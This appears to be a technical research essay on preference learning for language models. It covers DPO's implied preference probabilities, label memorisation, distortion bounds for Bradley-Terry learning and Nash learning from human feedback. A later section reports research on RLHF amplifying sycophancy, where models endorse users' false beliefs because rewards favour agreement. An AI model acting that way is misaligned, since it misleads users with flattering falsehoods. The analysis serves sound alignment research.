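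In a cleaner test from the same paper, the team labelled Anthropic's preference pairs at random with equal odds, so the correct preference probability for every training pair was one half. They trained Pythia-1.4B on these labels for three epochs, both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, with several values of β. The explicit model's training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that implies 50% for every pair. The DPO model's training loss fell almost to zero, which is possible only if it implied close to 100% for nearly every randomly chosen winner. On validation pairs with their original human labels, the DPO model's loss rose well above 0.69.

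In practice, a DPO policy can memorise individual labels that carry no information, and its implied probabilities on those pairs are then about as wrong as they can be.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute the difference to the size of the output layer, which has about 103 million parameters in the implicit model and 2,000 in the explicit one. This explains at most part of the difference, because both models share a backbone of more than a billion parameters, which should be enough to memorise the labels given enough training. The speed of learning may matter more. The implicit reward adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so the same learning rate can change it much faster than a single score, even when both models use similar values of β. The test also used more intensive training than usual, with three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The team's main DPO runs used one epoch at 10⁻⁶ and would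 presumably memorise less.

Their practical proposal is to train an explicit model first, then give its preference probabilities to DPO as soft labels, mixed with the original hard ones. Judged by the simulated population's rewards, the resulting policy won 68.0% of comparisons and DPO won 63.3%, averaged over two kinds of opponent. The new policy also predicted preferences more accurately than the DPO policy. Iterative DPO won 72.7% when the explicit model chose the preferred responses, but only 66.8% when an implicit reward chose them. Experiments by Lin and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

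Explicit reward models are not necessarily well calibrated either, so one that predicts the preferred response more often may still misjudge the size of the majority. In a further test, where a language-model judge supplied the true preferences, the explicit model picked the right response 82% of the time, but its probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points. *Diverging Preferences* also found that explicit reward models failed to detect which pairs people disagree about.

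### The missing comparison with human votes

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a DPO model's implied preference probabilities with the vote shares of many human raters on the same pairs. The main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. Li and colleagues had Gemini simulate votes for their study of automatic judges because most preference datasets have too few raters per pair. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets either use a single rater or publish only the combined label.

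The closest work with real people is on other kinds of model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sorts a language-model judge's verdicts into ten equal groups by confidence and checks how often people agreed with the judge in each group. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) divides an explicit reward model's predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the share of responses in that bin that won. Researchers could already apply either procedure to a DPO model, but, like other calibration tests, neither would show whether the model is right about individual pairs.

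A first version of the missing experiment needs no new votes. Suppose the model implies a probability q that people prefer y, and two randomly chosen people vote v₁ and v₂, with 1 for y and 0 for y'. Then

E[ (q − v₁)(q − v₂) ] = (q − p*)²

because the two votes are independent and each has mean p*. If a model implies 95% for the goldfish poem that 80% prefer, this product averages 0.0225, the square of the 15-point error. Averaged over many pairs, it measures the model's mean squared error without anyone knowing p* for any single pair. MultiPref has four votes on each of its 10,000 pairs, so researchers could train on most of them and test on the rest. With 2,000 test pairs and fairly accurate predictions, the standard error would be about 0.0015, small enough to detect a typical error of ten points, for which the mean square is 0.01. The real uncertainty would be larger, since the same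 227 people supplied all the votes.

A fuller version would collect fresh votes, for example from 50 people on each of 500 pairs. The vote share for an 80:20 pair would then have a typical error of six points, enough to see where the model goes wrong. Four comparisons would help to find the cause:

- An explicit reward model trained on the same labels. If it does as badly as DPO, the labels or the Bradley–Terry assumption are more likely to be at fault than the implicit reward.
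- The best Bradley–Terry fit to the human votes themselves, on prompts with at least three responses. Its error is the part that no scalar reward could avoid.
- The DPO model's predictions after multiplying all its margins by one constant, chosen on half of the pairs. If this removes most of the error, the model had learned the relative sizes of the majorities and training had merely stopped at the wrong scale.
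- Pairs from the training set and paraphrases of the test pairs. Errors on the first would reveal memorisation, and changes in the model's predictions that people's votes don't share would reveal sensitivity to wording.

The voters should come from the same pool as the people who labelled the training data. Otherwise, a difference between the two populations would look like a failure of the model. Almost all of the cost would come from collecting the 25,000 votes, and many preference datasets already contain far more labels than that.

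## Whether the preference probability is the right target

Even if a model passed that test, and its implied probabilities matched the votes of real people, those probabilities wouldn't show how much anyone cared. Suppose the model correctly implied that 80% of readers prefer poem A to poem B. The 80% might be almost indifferent, while the other 20% found poem A upsetting. One objection to p* as a target is that it gives all their preferences equal weight.

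### Equal shares, different intensities

Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the gap between their private rewards for the two poems measures how much they care. In all three populations below, A wins 80% of all choices.

| Population | Chance of choosing A | Average reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike | 80% | 1.39 |
| Half lean towards A, half are nearly certain | 61% and 99% | 2.52 |
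| 85% favour A, 15% detest it (a gap of −20) | 94% and almost 0% | −0.64 |

If annotators are anonymous and each labels one pair, every label favours A with probability 0.8 in all three populations. The datasets are therefore statistically identical at any size. But the average reward is higher for A in the first two populations and for B in the third, so no method can reliably tell from these labels which poem has the higher average.

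Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for every continuous model of choice. In one proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by 100 and, for each original member of the population, add 99 people whose reward for every response is zero. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the labels now come from people who choose at random. With a large enough multiplier, the labels are almost all coin flips, and nobody can recover a ranking from them. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if choice probabilities rose linearly with the reward gap. But the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference raises the choice probability little more than a fairly strong one does.

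Shirali and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the average to other ways of combining rewards. Choices reveal only the differences between a reader's rewards, so adding 10 to one reader's rewards for both poems changes no prediction about that reader. But it can change which reader counts as the worst off, and a rule that helps the worst-off reader might then choose a different poem. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

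### Learning more about each annotator

DPO treats the population as if it were one person with the average reward gap. If m̄ is that average gap and V is the variance of the gap across people, a Taylor expansion gives a better approximation:

p*(y ≻ y') ≈ σ(m̄) + ½ · σ''(m̄) · V

When m̄ is positive, σ'' is negative, so disagreement pulls p* towards one half. DPO leaves out the second term, so it tends to underestimate the average gap.

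Shirali and colleagues show that a broad class of estimators can't find V from anonymous labels, but pairs of labels from the same person are enough. Suppose half of all readers choose A 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. If each reader answered the question twice, independently, both answers would favour A in 65% of cases, compared with 64% if every reader chose A 80% of the time. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the choice probabilities, and dividing it by σ'(m̄)² gives an estimate of V. The correction raises the estimated gap from 1.39 to 1.53, close to the true average of 1.52.

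Researchers train a separate model to predict the labels that one person gives to two different pairs, then enter the same pair as both inputs, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

The correction works less well when people differ a lot. For the readers who choose A 61% and 99% of the time, the corrected formula gives at most about 75%, so no margin can produce an 80% vote. The best-fitting margin is about 1.85, closer to the true 2.52 than DPO's 1.39 but still well short. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a toy problem with 40 prompts and 40 responses, where it moved the policy from a compromise towards the responses with the highest average reward.

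Their other remedy needs much more information. Suppose there are n equally common types of people, and one person of each type labels every pair. Keep only the pairs on which all n agree. Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, the rewards of the different types add up:

P(all choose y, given that all agree) = σ(m₁ + … + m_n) = σ(n · m̄)

Given enough data, a DPO loss with the margin multiplied by n therefore recovers the average gap exactly. With the 61% and 99% types, both choose A 60.39% of the time and both choose B 0.39% of the time. The odds are about 155 to 1, and half their natural logarithm is 2.52, which is the average gap.

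This loss discards 39% of the pairs in that example. With ten types who each choose A 80% of the time, it would discard 89%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss computed directly from the policy and the reference policy can use the discarded pairs. The expected slope of a correct loss must be zero at the true average gap, whatever the types prefer. The argument needs four types. One almost always chooses y, another almost always chooses y' equally firmly, and two are undecided. Every likely pattern of labels then contains a disagreement. The condition on the expected slope must hold however the undecided types' preferences vary, which is possible only if the slope for each of these patterns is zero, so the patterns have no effect on training.

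A test on Llama-3-8B used Anthropic's dialogue data with simulated labels from three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs in the same order as the average reward.

| Model | Anonymous labels, ordinary loss | Unanimous labels, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Explicit reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

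The new loss improved DPO by 1 to 9 percentage points with each of the five random seeds. But the test did not show the method's main drawback, because the researchers redrew all three labels for each pair until they agreed. The method therefore lost no pairs to disagreement and used at least three times as many labels. The choice between an implicit and an explicit reward mattered far more than the choice of loss.

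Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method for cases where annotators' types are known. It trains a reward model for each type, averages the rewards, and uses the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label but requires several models. Halpern and colleagues describe information that is easier to collect. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types, and the time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

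### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

Anonymous comparisons can't determine the average exactly, but a policy might still come close to the best one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the person chooses y over y' with probability σ(κ · (u(y) − u(y'))). The number κ is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utilities. They write κ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight. At κ = 4.6, people choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons.

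The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the possible utility.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of readers get a utility of 1 from poem A and 0 from every other poem, while the remaining 97.7% get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. At κ = 4.6, readers choose each poem in any pair half the time, because the many weak preferences against A balance the few strong ones for it. With a large number of poems, no method can find A except by luck. A has an average utility of 0.023 and the others 0.0098, so choosing another poem reduces average utility by a factor of 2.34.

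Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

for large numbers of responses. Bradley–Terry learning, which covers both RLHF and DPO in their analysis, has a distortion of at most D(κ)² when there is no KL penalty.

| Chance of choosing an ideal response over a worthless one | Best guarantee for any method, D(κ) | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry learning, no KL penalty |
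|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.99% | 4.61 | 21.2 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, since the worst populations found so far give Bradley–Terry learning a distortion of about κ when κ is large, which is twice the optimum. More reliable choices increase the distortion because when people choose almost deterministically, their choices show which response they prefer but almost nothing about how much they prefer it.

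A KL limit can make Bradley–Terry learning far worse. Suppose 96% of readers get a utility of 1 from poem C, 0.22 from A and 0 from B, while 4% enjoy only B. At κ = 4.6, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time. If 99% of the sampled responses are C, comparisons with C determine the rewards, so B gets a higher reward than A. This does no harm if the policy is free to write C. But suppose the reference policy splits its output between A and B and almost never writes C, and the KL limit is log 2. The policy can then move all its output to B, but it can't make C common. RLHF therefore leads to B, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A.

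That is a fivefold loss. In the same construction at κ = 10, the factor is about 600, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it grows exponentially with κ. When developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion can be unbounded for any κ. The exponential result depends on a sampling distribution very different from the reference policy, so it matters mainly for reused datasets. Nobody has settled whether such losses can occur when the two distributions are the same.

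In this example the error comes from fitting the reward, not from p*. When asked directly, 70% of readers prefer A to B, but that comparison is so rare in the data that it barely affects the fitted reward.

### Using preference probabilities without a reward

Nash learning from human feedback uses the pairwise probabilities directly. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each writes a response and a random person picks the better one. The payoff of y against y' is

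M(y, y') = p*(y ≻ y') − p*(y' ≻ y)

With one prompt, a few responses and no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses such that no single response beats it on average. If one response wins a majority against each of the others, the lottery gives it probability 1.

In the three-poem cycle, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every win has a payoff of ⅓. Let a, b and c be the lottery's probabilities. It must not lose to any single poem:

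- against A: (c − b)/3 ≥ 0
- against B: (a − c)/3 ≥ 0
- against C: (b − a)/3 ≥ 0

Together these conditions require c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so each poem has a probability of one third. DPO would instead leave the reference policy unchanged.

In an uneven cycle, each poem's probability is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. In the three-group population of Procaccia and colleagues, 64% of choices favour A over B, 64% favour B over C and 55% favour C over A. The lottery chooses A and C 42% of the time each and B 15%, although B has a higher average win probability than C. A single score per response is not enough to work out these probabilities.

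Nash learning also achieves the best possible distortion, D(κ), and the proof is short. Let U be average utility, L = ¼ the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ the slope of a straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value at κ. For any two responses,

p*(y ≻ y') − ½ ≤ κ · ( L · U(y) − ℓ · U(y') )

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The left side of the inequality, averaged over both policies' responses, is therefore at least zero, which gives U(best)/U(Nash) ≤ L/ℓ = D(κ). Bradley–Terry learning compares responses only through their results against μ, so its proof has to use the inequality twice, which gives a bound of D(κ)².

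When a KL penalty keeps both players close to the reference policy, the Nash policy still has the same guarantee against every policy that is no further from the reference than the Nash policy itself.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* connects this game with IPO. Online IPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, not from a fixed distribution, and has a preference model label them. Training stops changing the policy when

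π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( p*(y ≻ π) / β )

which is IPO's usual solution with the policy itself in place of μ. Such a policy is the best reply to itself, so it is the Nash equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty.

In the even cycle, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Ordinary IPO on pairs from the reference policy gives 69% A, 3% B and 28% C, because C does well against a policy that mostly writes A. Online IPO gives 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. The gap widens as β shrinks, and eventually ordinary IPO would give only C, while online IPO would approach one third each.

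Nash-MD, an earlier algorithm for the same game, draws the opponent's response from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. If the blend contains only the current policy, Nash-MD becomes self-play, and its average update is the same as online IPO's. Online IPO changes the probabilities of both responses in each pair, whereas Nash-MD changes only one, so online IPO's updates may be less noisy. The equivalence doesn't extend to online DPO. With two responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same solution only if opinion splits evenly. Both online methods depend on how well the preference model estimates p*.

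These guarantees all concern one policy for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to services that know something about their users, such as their settings or past conversations. Each user still supplies one comparison but belongs to one or more known groups. The method learns a policy that depends on those groups and, with enough data, guarantees D(κ) within every group at once. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

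They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Knowing which groups a user belongs to can therefore recover some of what anonymous comparisons lose, though the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement if group membership is unrelated to taste.

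### When people prefer agreement to accuracy

Besides intensity, p* leaves out people's reasons for preferring a response. Those reasons may be bad, and a method that recovers p* faithfully will recover the resulting preferences too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false.

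One analysis takes prompts that express a false belief and divides the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. It measures bias as the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the population fits the Bradley–Terry model and the reward recovers p* exactly, this bias equals the average reward gap between the two kinds of response. The reward can therefore favour agreement on average even when the labels contain no noise and the reward model makes no mistakes.

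Training then enlarges the effect. Suppose there are two possible responses, one that agrees with a false belief and one that does not. 60% of people prefer the one that agrees, and the reference policy writes it 20% of the time. The optimal policy writes it 27% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.1. The policy's implicit reward gives the correct preference probability of 60% in both cases.

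With many responses of each kind, the direction of the change depends on more than the average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that sycophancy rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. At small β, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can determine which average is higher. Shapira and colleagues add that there is little sycophancy to amplify if the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs. But in the example above, at β = 0.1, even an agreement rate of 0.1% would grow to 5.5%.

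One experiment tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. It added mistaken suggestions from a user to factual questions, generated 64 responses to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The next step was to sample several responses from a model and keep the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

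This is good evidence for the amplification step, but it doesn't show that the annotators were biased. A reward model might score a false answer higher because it can't detect the error, even if most people would prefer the correction. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people favoured responses that matched a user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person may hold the misconception. If so, p* for users would be more biased than p* for independent annotators.

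One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at the reference policy's level. In the example, the penalty is log 1.5, or 0.41, which removes the whole gap. The policy then still agrees 20% of the time, but its implied preference probability is 50% instead of 60%, so the developer has deliberately given up p*. The proposal remains theoretical, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs during training.

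### The defence of the preference probability

The main advantage of p* is that people's votes can prove an estimate of it wrong. If a model implies that 95% of readers prefer poem A, but only 80 out of 100 randomly chosen readers do, the model has overestimated the majority. Vote counts can't test a claim about average reward, because the three populations in the first table have different average rewards but would vote the same way.

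Repeated choices by the same people would help distinguish those populations, but only with an assumption about what consistency means. Under the Bradley–Terry model, consistent choices imply strong feelings. A reader who always picks the poem with shorter lines, without caring much, has an infinite reward gap. Another reader may care deeply about both poems, choose each half the time, and have a gap of zero. Averaging their rewards would let the first reader decide the result. Gölz and colleagues prevent this by limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 and giving everyone the same κ, but those limits are a judgement about how much each person's feelings should count. Using p* counts each person equally and avoids comparing one person's feelings with another's.

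Shirali and colleagues, who argue for average reward, accept part of this. They write that in some settings it is doubtful that a reward function exists, and that the objective should then use choice probabilities. They also regard how to combine preferences as a social and political question. In their survey data, average reward and average win probability usually ranked the options in the same order, so the distinction may matter less on many questions than the constructed examples suggest.

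In principle, p* is also the right quantity for claims about majorities. Most people prefer A to B exactly when p* is above one half. The pairwise probabilities also determine whether one response beats all others or the majorities form a cycle. Average rewards don't determine either result. In the third population of the first table, for example, B has the higher average reward, but 80% of choices are for A.

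Even someone who cares only about average utility has a reason to estimate p*. Nash learning takes only pairwise probabilities as input, and when each person gives one anonymous comparison, no other method can guarantee lower distortion.
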